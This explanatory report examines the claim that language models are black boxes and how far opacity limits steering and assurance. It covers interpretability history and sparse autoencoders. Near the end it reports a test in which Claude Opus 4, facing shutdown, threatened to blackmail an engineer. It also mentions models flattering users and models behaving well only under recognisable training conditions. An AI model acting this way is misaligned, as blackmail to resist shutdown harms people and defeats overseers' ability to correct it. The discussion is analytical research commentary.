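# Large language models as black boxes: where the claim came from and how far it limits control of their behaviour

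## What does it mean to call a language model a black box?

A large language model is a program that computes which piece of text is likely to come next, given the text so far. A chatbot such as ChatGPT repeats this step until its answer is complete. People often call these models black boxes. In general, a black box is a system that an observer knows only through its inputs and outputs. But writers who apply the phrase to language models or, earlier, to other kinds of machine learning mean different things by it. Some mean that outsiders are not allowed to look inside, some that nobody can explain what happens inside, and some that nobody can predict what the model will do. Many people also conclude from the phrase that nobody can reliably control such a system. Whether that follows depends on which meaning they have in mind.

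### How a language model produces text

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are short strings of characters that may be whole words, punctuation marks, or fragments with no meaning of their own. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and these three are numbered 359, 71 and 66291.

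The model replaces each of these numbers with a vector, a list of numbers that roughly encodes what the token might mean. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all modern large language models, each layer has an attention step, which mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a feed-forward step, which then transforms each vector separately. For example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal features if "baseball" appears earlier in the text.

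This arithmetic uses two kinds of numbers. Weights, also called parameters, describe the connections inside the network and stay the same for every input after training. A large model has billions or even trillions of them, according to *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, a 2025 overview in Quanta Magazine. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, so they differ from text to text.

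After the last layer, the model has a score z for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing exp(z_k), for each token k, by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. With a vocabulary of three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Pizard, Moreira and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Large Language Models for Qualitative Synthesis*, write the result as P(w_i | w_1, …, w_{i−1}), the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it. The program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. If it always picks the most probable token, the same input always gives the same output. Tools like ChatGPT generally pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, which is why the same question can get different answers.

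An algorithm sets a language model's weights during training. In the first stage, pretraining, the weights start at random values and the model predicts the next token in a vast collection of text. After each prediction, the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens to pretrain Llama 3. The next stage is post-training, which includes instruction tuning, where developers train the model on a much smaller set of instructions paired with correct responses. They then ask human raters which outputs are better and adjust the weights to make outputs like the preferred ones more likely. Developers also train some models to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. When training ends, developers freeze the weights, and users' messages do not change them.

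A user can alter the text that the model conditions on. A prompt is the input text that someone gives the model. In a commercial product, the user's prompt usually comes after a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer or the business that deploys the model. A bank, for example, might instruct the model to discuss only the bank's own accounts. The context is everything the model conditions on when it computes the next token: the system prompt, the user's messages, any documents or worked examples, and the part of the answer it has already produced. Adding a few solved examples to the context often improves performance on a task without changing any weights, an effect that researchers call in-context learning.

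### Three kinds of opacity

Access opacity means that the observer is not allowed to see the weights, the training data or the internal states. Pizard and colleagues use this sense when they describe tools like ChatGPT as effectively black boxes. They tried using language models to combine the findings of many studies, and they object that companies withhold key details of models and training data and that a deployed system may change over time. An outside scientist therefore cannot audit the tool or repeat the work.

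Mechanistic opacity means that an observer can see a model's numbers but cannot explain in understandable terms how they produce its behaviour. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a philosophical paper, uses "black box" in this sense, to mean that we can see the inputs and outputs but not why one leads to the other. The paper gives complexity beyond human comprehension as one of the main reasons for this opacity.

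Behavioural unpredictability means that nobody can accurately predict a model's output for a new input without running the model. Keller and Eisenmann describe the black-box problem in a similar way, as a puzzle about capabilities and behaviours that researchers fail to predict from the training objective, the data and the architecture. This unpredictability is separate from the random draw of a token at the end of each step. Even if a model always picks the most probable token, which involves no chance, an observer will usually still have to run it to find out what it writes.

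### Four cases

Customers of a closed commercial model send it text and read its replies, but they do not see its weights or activations. Some companies also hide the full reasoning that the model writes before its answer. The developer's own staff can see all of this, so access opacity affects customers and outside researchers but not the company.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run it, read every weight and record every activation. This removes most of the access opacity, although the training data may stay secret, but the mechanistic opacity remains. Quanta Magazine describes the parameters and activations as data that any neuroscientist would envy, but says they do not provide an explanation and are of little use for predicting how the model will respond to new prompts.

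Developers understand the training procedure. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first class on machine learning often have to program it themselves, and locates the opacity in the trained network. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that even designers with full access to the learning process might not understand how the network learns. The two positions are compatible because someone can know the rule for changing a weight without knowing why an enormous number of such changes produced these particular weights.

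A double pendulum is nearly the reverse of an open-weight model. It consists of one arm hanging from a pivot and a second arm hanging from the end of the first. Its mechanism is fully known, because two angles describe its position and a short set of equations from classical mechanics governs its motion. But at intermediate energies the motion is chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start grows until two runs look nothing alike. Occasionally an arm flips over the top, at seemingly random times. Haham and Kol (2026), in *Flip rate prediction in the double pendulum*, calculated the average rate of these flips but did not predict when single flips would happen. Their calculated rate agreed with the average over many simulated runs to within 1%, and with individual chaotic runs to within a few percent.

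Some predictions are certain even for a double pendulum. If both masses, both arm lengths and the strength of gravity equal 1, the potential energy is V = 3 − 2 cos θ₁ − cos θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles of the upper and lower arm from the downward vertical. An arm passes the top when its angle equals π, so V must be at least 2 for the lower arm to pass the top and at least 4 for the upper arm. A pendulum with a total energy below 2 therefore never flips, however irregular its motion. So calling a system unpredictable makes little sense without saying which of its features one wants to predict.

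Aspirin's effects were fairly predictable even when its mechanism was unknown. It was on the market by 1900 (Cadavid, 2017, *Aspirin*), and households used it for decades against fever, pain and inflammation before anyone knew how it worked. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin suppresses the body's production of prostaglandins, which play a part in inflammation. *Variability in the Responsiveness to Low-Dose Aspirin* credits P. Majerus and collaborators with working out the molecular details in the mid-1970s. The effect on prostaglandins does not account for everything aspirin does against inflammation, and researchers later found a further mechanism.

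Researchers still needed trials after they had explained how aspirin works, because they could not tell from the mechanism whether low doses would prevent preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy with high blood pressure. Doctors now prescribe low doses for this purpose. Cadavid reports that some trials found no clear benefit, while a review of 46 trials with 32,891 patients found that aspirin cut the risk by 17%.

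### Opaque to whom, and when

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys gives an influential definition of opacity, with computer simulations in mind. On his definition, a process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t when X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Humphreys argues that most simulations run so fast and involve so many steps that no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand the computation.

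The double pendulum also appears in his paper. His critics had used it as an example of a system whose equations only a computer can solve, and he replied that if mathematicians found exact solutions for such a model, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. So the opacity he describes lies in the long computation between the equations and the result, while the equations themselves may be perfectly clear.

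The definition names an agent and a time, so a system's opacity depends partly on who is studying it and when. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) applies this to artificial intelligence, holding that a computing system is opaque only in relation to a particular agent. A customer using a commercial chatbot knows her question and the reply. An engineer at the company also knows the system prompt, the architecture and the training data, and can record the activations behind that reply, so the model is less opaque to the engineer. (Strictly, the definition is all or nothing, and the engineer too lacks some of the relevant elements. This comparison needs a definition of partial opacity, which Humphreys remarks in a footnote that readers can construct for themselves.) If researchers find out next year how the model does addition, it will be less opaque to them than it is today, even with the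 same weights.

It is harder to say which elements count as relevant. *Grounds for trust* (2019) takes them to be the steps of a justification, and calls a process opaque to an agent who lacks access to those steps and cannot survey them. Access and the ability to survey should be kept separate here, because publishing a model gives everyone access to its weights but hardly helps anyone survey them. A March 2026 post on the blog Crooked Timber treats opacity as a practical matter of whether the person responsible can inspect the steps in time for the decision, and whether the output is worth the effort of inspection. By that standard, other people's minds are often opaque too. Humphreys mentions a related and much older dispute about whether users of a scientific instrument must know what happens between input and output to know that the display shows something real.

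### Steering, assurance and the argument from opacity

"Control" can also mean two things, steering or assurance. Steering means changing a model's behaviour in a chosen direction by prompting it, training it or editing its internal states. Assurance means justified confidence that the model will behave as intended on untested inputs. A company that adds "answer in French" to its system prompt and gets French replies has steered the model. It has assurance only if it has good reason to expect French replies even when a customer pastes in a long Spanish contract or tries to make the model answer in another language.

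The double pendulum illustrates the difference. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues, 2025) describes a robotics contest in which teams had to swing a real double pendulum from hanging to upright and keep it there, essentially by driving one of its two joints. The organisers applied forces to the arms at random times, and the controllers had no information about these disturbances. One of the four finalists, a program that had learned from recordings of the real machine, was very robust to them. It did not need to forecast a chaotic path far ahead, because its learned model predicted one step ahead and it could correct as it went. Builders of such controllers may not even need the machine's specifications at the start. *Real-Time Nonlinear MPC via Sequential Quadratic Programming* (2026) describes a later edition of the contest in which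 teams started without knowing the pendulum's parameters.

So people can steer a chaotic system, but they can be less sure that a controller will work when conditions vary. In simulation, the organisers also measured how often each controller succeeded under conditions such as noise, delay and inaccurate model parameters. For the version with the motor at the elbow, the best of the four finalists scored 0.75, so on average a quarter of its attempts failed. The score covers only the disturbances the organisers thought of.

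The inference from opacity to lack of control runs as follows:

1. Language models are opaque.
2. Nobody can reliably control what is opaque.
3. Therefore nobody can reliably control language models.

A version of this argument appears in the philosophical literature. Discussing Humphreys's views, *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) infers a lack of "epistemic control" over a network's outputs from the fact that no one can tell how the network represents the thing under study. But this concerns scientists who want to know what an output is based on, which is different from getting a model to follow instructions. The argument is valid only if "opaque" and "control" each keep the same meaning throughout.

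If "opaque" refers to access, the first premise is true of closed models for outsiders but false for the companies that build them. The second premise looks wrong about steering, since customers routinely change the behaviour of closed models with prompts, even though they cannot edit the weights or activations directly. It is more plausible about assurance, because an outsider who tests a model today cannot check that the company will serve the same model next month.

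If "opaque" refers to mechanism, the first premise also applies to developers, to a degree that depends on how much researchers have explained. Aspirin then counts against the second premise on steering, because people used it to reduce fevers for some seventy years before Vane's finding. Long experience with aspirin also gave them some assurance about the next patient with a fever, but it was a poor guide to preeclampsia, for which doctors needed new trials. It is much less clear what would count as a representative trial for a language model, which accepts any text, including text written to make it fail.

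The second premise is most convincing on the behavioural reading. If nobody could predict at all how changing a prompt would affect the output, nobody could steer the model in a chosen direction. But on this reading the first premise is an exaggeration, because anyone who has used a chatbot can predict that a request for French will usually produce French. The unpredictability is partial, as with the pendulum, and how much it matters depends on how often exceptions occur and how much harm they do. An instruction that works 99 times out of 100 is a good way to steer a model, but it fails ten thousand times in a million requests.

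## Where did the description come from, and why was it applied to language models?

The term "black box" comes from electrical engineering, and at first it did not suggest that a system was out of control. An engineer received a sealed box with terminals, applied voltages to some, took readings at others, and tried to work out what the box contained. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby turned this exercise into a general theory as part of cybernetics, which he defined as the science of control and communication in animals and machines.

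### Ashby's procedure

Some black boxes were real sealed devices. When a secret bomb-sight went wrong, someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it for repair or scrap it. Ashby thought the same kind of problem was far more common. A doctor faces it when testing a patient with brain damage, and so does a child learning which movement of a door handle releases the latch.

In Ashby's procedure, the experimenter first decides which inputs to use and which outputs to record, since any real object has endless numbers of both. He then acts on the box and writes down the state of the input and the output at each moment. Ashby called this record a protocol. At the start the experimenter has no reason to prefer one input to another, so he may as well choose by throwing dice.

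In one of Ashby's examples the box has two possible inputs, α and β, and four possible outputs, f, g, h and j. The protocol covers 17 moments. The experimenter goes through it and notes which output followed each combination of input and output:

| Input | After f | After g | After h | After j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | j | j | f |
| β | h | never observed | h | f |

Every combination that occurred more than once had the same result each time, so the experimenter can treat the box as a determinate machine and use the table to predict its behaviour. He can also use the table to control the box without knowing what is inside. If the output is f and he wants j, he can set the input to β, which gives h, and then to α, which gives j.

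The output g occurred only once, at the start, when the input was α. No other output leads back to g, so the experimenter cannot find out what would have followed g if the input had been β. Ashby called such states inaccessible. One of his examples was a new type of enemy mine that explodes while someone is investigating it.

The experimenter also cannot work out the mechanism from the table. Ashby cited Claude Shannon's result that an indefinitely large number of different relay networks can produce any given behaviour. Someone with a complete table could therefore control the box perfectly, and be sure of its behaviour for as long as the box stayed the same, without being able to tell how it worked. Ashby did not consider this a defect. He pointed out that a child learns to ride a bicycle without knowing about the forces that hold the metal together, and suggested that real objects "are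 in fact all Black Boxes".

He also considered systems that the observer can only partly see. The observer can often still predict such a system by taking earlier inputs into account, because they determine the state of the hidden part. A language model with fixed weights is similar, because its activations follow entirely from the weights and the text so far. A customer who knows the whole text, including the system prompt, could therefore in principle tabulate the model's behaviour without seeing its activations.

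In practice the table would be impossibly large, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different prompts of just ten tokens. Ashby knew that his method became too laborious for large systems, and he advised seeking less information about them. An astronomer studying a cluster of 20,000 stars should not try to trace the path of every star, but may well be able to find out whether the cluster will contract into a ball or spread into a disc. This is the same kind of question as whether a double pendulum has enough energy to flip.

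### Neural networks in the 1990s

Researchers on artificial neural networks used the phrase "black box" as a complaint. In *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, Baron (1994) wrote that the knowledge a network acquires is hard to show, so networks appear as black boxes whose decisions nobody can explain. Dean Pomerleau had already met this problem in 1991, according to *Can we open the black box of AI?*, a Nature feature by Castelvecchi (2016). Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was driving a Humvee through city streets to teach a computer with a camera how to drive.

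Some researchers thought they could answer the complaint with mathematics. In *Are artificial neural networks black boxes?*, Benítez, Castro and Requena (1997) showed that one class of neural networks is equal to a class of systems built from fuzzy rules. An example of a fuzzy rule is "if the temperature is high, open the valve", where "the temperature is high" can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Benítez and colleagues thought people would stop regarding networks as black boxes once they could read them as rules.

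To make the translation they needed a new logical operator, which they defined with the help of a concept called f-duality. A little algebra shows the idea for one common type of artificial neuron, which adds up its weighted inputs and applies the logistic function f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) to the sum. Take two weighted inputs, a and b, and let p = f(a) and q = f(b) be the degrees to which each of them counts as "large". The neuron's output is then

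f(a + b) = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

So the output depends only on the two degrees, and the neuron acts as a rule for combining two conditions. If both conditions hold to degree 0.8, the combination holds to degree 0.94. If both hold to degree 0.2, the result is 0.06, and if one is 0.8 and the other 0.2, they cancel out and the result is 0.5.

This translation is exact, but it does not make anything shorter. If each neuron becomes a rule, a network with ten neurons becomes ten rules, which a person can read, and a network with a million neurons becomes a million rules, which nobody can. The complaint survived. van der Zwaag, Spaanenburg and Slump (2002), in *Analysis of neural networks in terms of domain functions*, still reported that people saw neural networks as a "magic tool" and even more as a mysterious black box. In 2005 the journal that had published the 1997 paper carried one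 by Kolman and Margaliot with the title *Are artificial neural networks white boxes?*

### The debate of 2016 to 2019

By 2016 companies and public bodies were using machine learning to score credit, detect fraud and predict whether offenders would commit new crimes, and the people affected also had reason to want an explanation. Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine thinks* (2016), distinguished three sources of opacity in such systems. Companies and states may keep an algorithm secret. The people affected may lack the technical training to understand it. And machine-learning algorithms may be hard to understand because of how they work and the scale at which they operate.

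Secrecy is what this report calls access opacity, and the difficulty of the algorithms themselves is mechanistic opacity. Technical illiteracy has no counterpart among the three kinds of opacity introduced earlier, because it depends on the observer's education. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016) describes how Dmitry Malioutov, a research scientist at IBM, built a model for a large insurance corporation and could not explain it to the client, whose staff had no training in machine learning. Training might have helped them, but it would not help an expert who can read all of a network's weights and still cannot see what they do.

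Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objected that researchers were calling models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant. He treated "black box" as the opposite of "transparent" and distinguished three senses of transparency. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. In a looser sense, a model is transparent if each part has an intuitive meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree stands for patients with high blood pressure. In the third sense, a training algorithm is transparent if someone can prove that it will reach a unique solution. Lipton noted that humans are not transparent in any of these senses. People can explain their decisions afterwards, but he warned that such explanations, from people or machines, can be plausible but misleading.

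He also questioned why anyone should want interpretability, arguing that if trust only means confidence that a model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves it whether or not anyone understands the model. The subheading of Scientific American's version of Castelvecchi's article said, by contrast, that scientists need to understand how machines learn before they trust them.

Lipton did think understanding a model could matter when it is used under different conditions from those it was tested in, and he gave a medical example. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia had assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, which was correct for the data because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed care most urgently, patients with asthma would have received less of the treatment that was keeping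 them alive. The prediction would have passed an ordinary accuracy test. To foresee the harm, someone had to notice that the model associated asthma with lower risk and know that the treatment explained it.

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions people should use models that are interpretable by design instead of trying to explain black boxes. Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, give sparse linear models and decision trees as examples of interpretable models. Lipton's paper gives a reason to be cautious about this remedy, since a very deep decision tree or a very long list of rules may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He added that even the weights of a linear model can mislead. For example, vaccination may appear to be linked to a higher or a lower risk of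 flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity.

Rudin's advice is easy to follow when a short list of rules works about as well as a neural network, as it may for a loan or parole decision. It is much harder to apply to chatbots, because nobody can write a short list of rules that drafts letters, translates contracts and debugs programs.

### Why the label stuck to language models

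Language models fitted almost every existing use of the phrase "black box". They were far too large for anyone to check by hand. Singh and colleagues conclude that a human cannot feasibly inspect or comprehend the units of models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. If a model has 100 billion weights and uses each once per token, a person doing one multiplication a second, without sleeping, would need more than 3,000 years to compute a single token. Such a model falls far short of Lipton's strictest test of transparency.

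Access to the models became more restricted at about the same time. OpenAI had released the weights of GPT-2, but it offered GPT-3 only through an interface that took in text and returned text. Singh and colleagues point out that most methods for explaining a model as a whole require its weights, so outsiders cannot apply them to a model like GPT-4. Methods that trace behaviour back to the training data are also hard to use, because the data are often unknown or inaccessible. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) reports that by then developers no longer generally disclosed the techniques they used to train their newest models.

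The models also turned out to have abilities that nobody had specified. Bowman, a researcher at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, explains that developers can forecast very well how accurately a new model will predict text. OpenAI forecast a measure of this kind for GPT-4 from small models that together took about 0.1% of the resources of the final one. But the forecast gave little indication of which skills the model would have. As models grew, scores on some of the 202 language tasks in BIG-Bench rose gradually, while scores on others jumped suddenly, stayed flat, went up and down, or fell. Bowman therefore compares investing in a larger model to "buying a mystery box".

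GPT-3 is his main example. Its design hardly differed from that of the original GPT, but training it took roughly 20,000 times as much computation. Researchers seem to have discovered only after training that it could learn practical tasks from a few examples in the prompt. They found only several months after its public release that it did better on hard problems when asked to write out its reasoning. Professional forecasters also underestimated progress. In a competition in the summer of 2021, they predicted the best scores on two tasks for each of the next four years. Within one year, models had substantially exceeded the consensus forecast for 2024.

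These surprises concern what a future model will be able to do. Predicting how an existing model will answer a new prompt is a different problem, although people call both unpredictability. Once GPT-3 existed, researchers could study its abilities by trying out prompts, much as Ashby's experimenter tried out inputs. The surprising abilities also gave users new ways to steer the model, such as putting a few examples in the prompt or asking for the reasoning first.

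### Bowman's two claims

Two of the eight claims in Bowman's paper are relevant to the argument that people lack control over language models because the models are opaque. The fourth is that there are no reliable techniques for steering the models' behaviour, and the fifth is that experts cannot yet interpret their inner workings. Bowman gives separate evidence for each.

Bowman considers prompting, training on human demonstrations, and training on human preferences as ways to steer models. He says these techniques produce useful systems but cannot guarantee that a model will behave appropriately in every plausible situation. His evidence is how models behave. They misread ambiguous instructions and flatter users by agreeing with their stated opinions. Microsoft tested its Bing chatbot extensively before launch, but early versions still produced bizarre and manipulative replies.

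Bowman wrote that, as of early 2023, no technique could satisfactorily lay out what knowledge, reasoning or goals a model was using when it produced an output. Researchers had coarse tools for detecting a few specific kinds of information inside a model, but methods that seemed to provide insight had often turned out to be severely misleading. He also thought that any precise explanation would be too complex for a human to understand.

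He does not derive the fourth claim from the fifth, and some of what he reports suggests that models can become easier to steer without becoming easier to interpret. Many control techniques worked better on larger models, at least for simple tasks, because larger models have a better grasp of human language and concepts. Those models were no easier to interpret. If opacity prevented steering, we would expect larger models to have become harder to steer on every kind of task.

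But Bowman also describes a problem that seeing inside the model would help with. More capable models are better at recognising the circumstances in which developers train them, so they may learn to behave as expected only in those circumstances. A test under similar conditions would miss this. A developer who could see what the model was responding to might catch it, much as knowing how doctors treated asthma patients explained the odd prediction about them. So not understanding a model's internal mechanisms is a more serious obstacle to checking that it will behave as intended than to steering it.

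### Later statements and dissent

People who sell these models have also claimed that nobody understands them. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". *The Black Box Myth* (Salvaggio, 2025) quotes this passage and Amodei's further remark that such a lack of understanding is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. That remark is hard to accept as it stands, since people took aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it worked. Amodei might reply that aspirin is one small molecule with a few uses, whereas companies sell language models for almost any task that involves text.

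Academic surveys agree with him about current knowledge. In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) write that language models generally remain black boxes because people do not understand how their inner workings lead to their predictions. The subject was still pressing in June 2026, when Science published Horvitz and West's article *A narrowing window to understand AI*.

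American Scientist's *Escaping AI’s Magic Black Box* (2025) concludes that people cannot repair a technology they do not understand when it does not work as intended. This seems too strong, because developers do repair some faults without understanding them, by training a model further until an unwanted behaviour becomes rarer. However, they often cannot tell whether they have removed the cause or only the symptom they were testing for.

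By contrast, the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, claimed in written evidence to the UK House of Lords in 2023 that the black-box problem had been resolved. This is hard to reconcile with what researchers were writing. Bowman had stated earlier that year that experts could not yet interpret the models. Two years later, Amodei said that his own company had no solution, although he had a strong commercial reason to announce one.

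A more interesting objection came from Robin Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming. She argued in 2023, on the blog of Communications of the ACM, that a neural network is a white box, full of arithmetic that anyone can follow. She was responding to Matt Welsh's statement in the magazine that nobody understands how large AI models work, and she asked what it would mean to understand them. In her view, the trouble starts when people try to force the results into familiar concepts. For example, they look inside a network that recognises dogs for a part that stands for a wet nose or fur, and call the network mysterious when they can't find one. But a machine need not divide the world up as humans do, and people may not know which features they use themselves. They may recognise a dog by its gait or the tilt of its head.

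She is right that anyone who has the weights can inspect the arithmetic. But she concedes mechanistic opacity when she accepts that people cannot fit the results into familiar concepts. Her example also suits images better than text. She remarks that word data come from people, so it is no surprise if a system trained on them reflects human categories. Bowman's survey cites some early evidence for this from studies in which models' internal representations of colour words closely matched human colour perception.

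Salvaggio, a fellow at the website Tech Policy Press, complains instead that companies benefit from the air of mystery, which makes their products seem more impressive and draws attention away from decisions that they understand. Companies choose the training data, write the system prompt, and decide how to filter what users type and what the model returns. Salvaggio calls these "design decisions", not "black box algorithms". He accepts that nobody can explain how the connections inside a network produce a given output, and he considers interpretability a real and fascinating area of research.

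One of Salvaggio's examples is a test in which Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at an invented company. The model received emails showing that an engineer planned to shut it down and implying that he was cheating on his spouse. In 84% of its responses, it threatened to blackmail the engineer. When the news site Axios reported this, it reminded readers that the inner workings of such models are a black box. Salvaggio replies that there was little mystery, because the testers had written a scenario that left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting the shutdown, and it continued the story accordingly.

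The scenario explains much of the result, but Salvaggio exaggerates when he calls the blackmail inevitable. If 84% of the responses contained a threat, the prompt alone was not enough to predict whether the next one would. An explanation of the model's mechanism would have to account for why the threats were so common and why different wording might have made them rarer.

His charge is more convincing for the decisions that companies make in plain language. Salvaggio writes that when Elon Musk's chatbot Grok was launched with the promise that it would seek the truth, its main innovation was an instruction in the system prompt to give truthful answers and to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. A customer who could not see that instruction might have attributed the chatbot's manner to something unfathomable in the network. The company's own staff had written the instruction, so the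 company could have published it without any advance in interpretability.

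## What have researchers found by decomposing a model's internal activity?

Bowman wrote in early 2023 that no technique could lay out what a language model was using to produce an output. Researchers could already record every activation, and the obvious way to interpret the recordings was to look at one neuron at a time. Neurons in a language model are units of the feed-forward step, and each produces a single number. If each neuron had responded to one recognisable thing, such as French text or a complaint, researchers could have labelled the neurons and read off what the network had detected.

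Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In an older network that classifies images, a single neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Someone who sees that such a neuron is active cannot tell which of its triggers is present.

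### Why neurons mix things up

One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a pattern of activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept or function. According to the hypothesis, each feature has its own combination of neurons, and the combinations overlap. (Some researchers have since questioned how far this is true of real language models.)

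A layer with only two neurons is enough to show how this could work. Its activations are a pair of numbers, which we can draw as an arrow on a sheet of paper. Suppose the network has to keep track of three features, and uses three arrows of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Korean text | 1 | 0 |
| Citation | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Dialogue | −0.5 | −0.87 |

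Neuron 1 changes with all three features and neuron 2 with two of them, so both are polysemantic. But we can still tell the features apart by looking at both neurons together. To measure a feature's strength, we multiply each neuron's activation by that neuron's number in the feature's row, add the two products, and count any negative result as zero. For Korean text, the activations are (1, 0), and the sums are 1 for Korean, −0.5 for citation and −0.5 for dialogue. Setting the negative sums to zero leaves only Korean, at its correct strength.

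The scheme starts to fail when features occur together. For a citation in Korean, the two arrows add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the results are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so we find the right two features at half their strength. If all three features are present, the arrows cancel out and the layer records nothing. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once, which is a reasonable assumption about text, since most passages have nothing to do with most subjects. Real layers also have thousands of dimensions rather than two. This leaves room for a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles, and features stored along them interfere with each other very little.

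Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic first hoped to train models without superposition, but they found that neurons could still be polysemantic even in models trained so that only one neuron could be active at a time. They explain this with a toy network that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines a different next token. If the neuron comes on only for A, the network can predict the next token with certainty for A, but for the other features it can only narrow the choice to three equally likely tokens. Its average loss, the quantity that training reduces, is then ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron comes on for both A and B, the network can always narrow the choice to two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Because this loss is lower, training favours a neuron that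 responds to two features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken and colleagues instead left the model unchanged and trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the model's activations into features. The autoencoder learns a long list of features and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of them.

The first step is encoding. Let x be the vector of activations that the model produces at one token. For each feature i, the autoencoder calculates how active the feature is:

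f_i = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

Here w_i is a learned vector, b_i is a learned number, and the dot means multiplying and adding as in the example above. The function ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

The second step is decoding, in which the autoencoder tries to rebuild the original activations from the features:

x̂ = c + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_F d_F

Each d_i is a learned vector that gives the direction of feature i in the space of activations, c is a learned constant vector, and F is the number of features. Nobody tells the autoencoder what the features should be. During training, an algorithm adjusts all the learned numbers to reduce a loss. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use this one, averaged over many activation vectors:

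L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1 ‖d_1‖ + f_2 ‖d_2‖ + … + f_F ‖d_F‖)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which rises as the features become more active, and λ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length of each d_i because the autoencoder could otherwise lower it without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the feature activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

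The three arrows show why the penalty is necessary. The activations (1, 0) equal one unit of the Korean feature. Because the arrows sum to zero, the same activations also equal two units of Korean plus one each of citation and dialogue. Both descriptions have a reconstruction error of zero, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second. Training therefore favours the first, which a person would call correct.

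Once training is done, researchers still have to work out what each feature means. They usually collect the texts on which it is most active and look for what these have in common.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues studied a model with one layer and 512 neurons in its feed-forward step. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on the model's activations at 8 billion data points, and examined one set of 4,096 features in detail. They argued that the typical feature in this set could be interpreted, but left open whether the model is really made of these features or whether they are just a convenient description that researchers impose afterwards.

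At the time it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They took activations from the middle of the network, where they expected to find abstract concepts, and trained three autoencoders on them, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token.

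They found features for famous people, cities, brain science and security flaws in code. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. The passages that activated it most strongly were almost all about the bridge. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on activations from text. Anthropic added in its announcement that the feature responded to discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek.

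The label is only approximate. Templeton and colleagues found that similar bridges and other tourist attractions also activated the feature weakly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical review posted online, objects that the feature is mostly active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Both observations can be true, because activations strong enough to reliably indicate the bridge may be rare. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the share of all the features that were interpretable at just under half, and notes that Claude itself did the interpreting.

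So far this evidence is only correlational. The feature tends to be active when the bridge is present, but the model might not use it. A car's speedometer needle follows the car's speed almost perfectly, yet pushing the needle does not make the car go faster. To find out whether something inside a system affects its behaviour, researchers have to change it, keep the rest the same, and see what happens.

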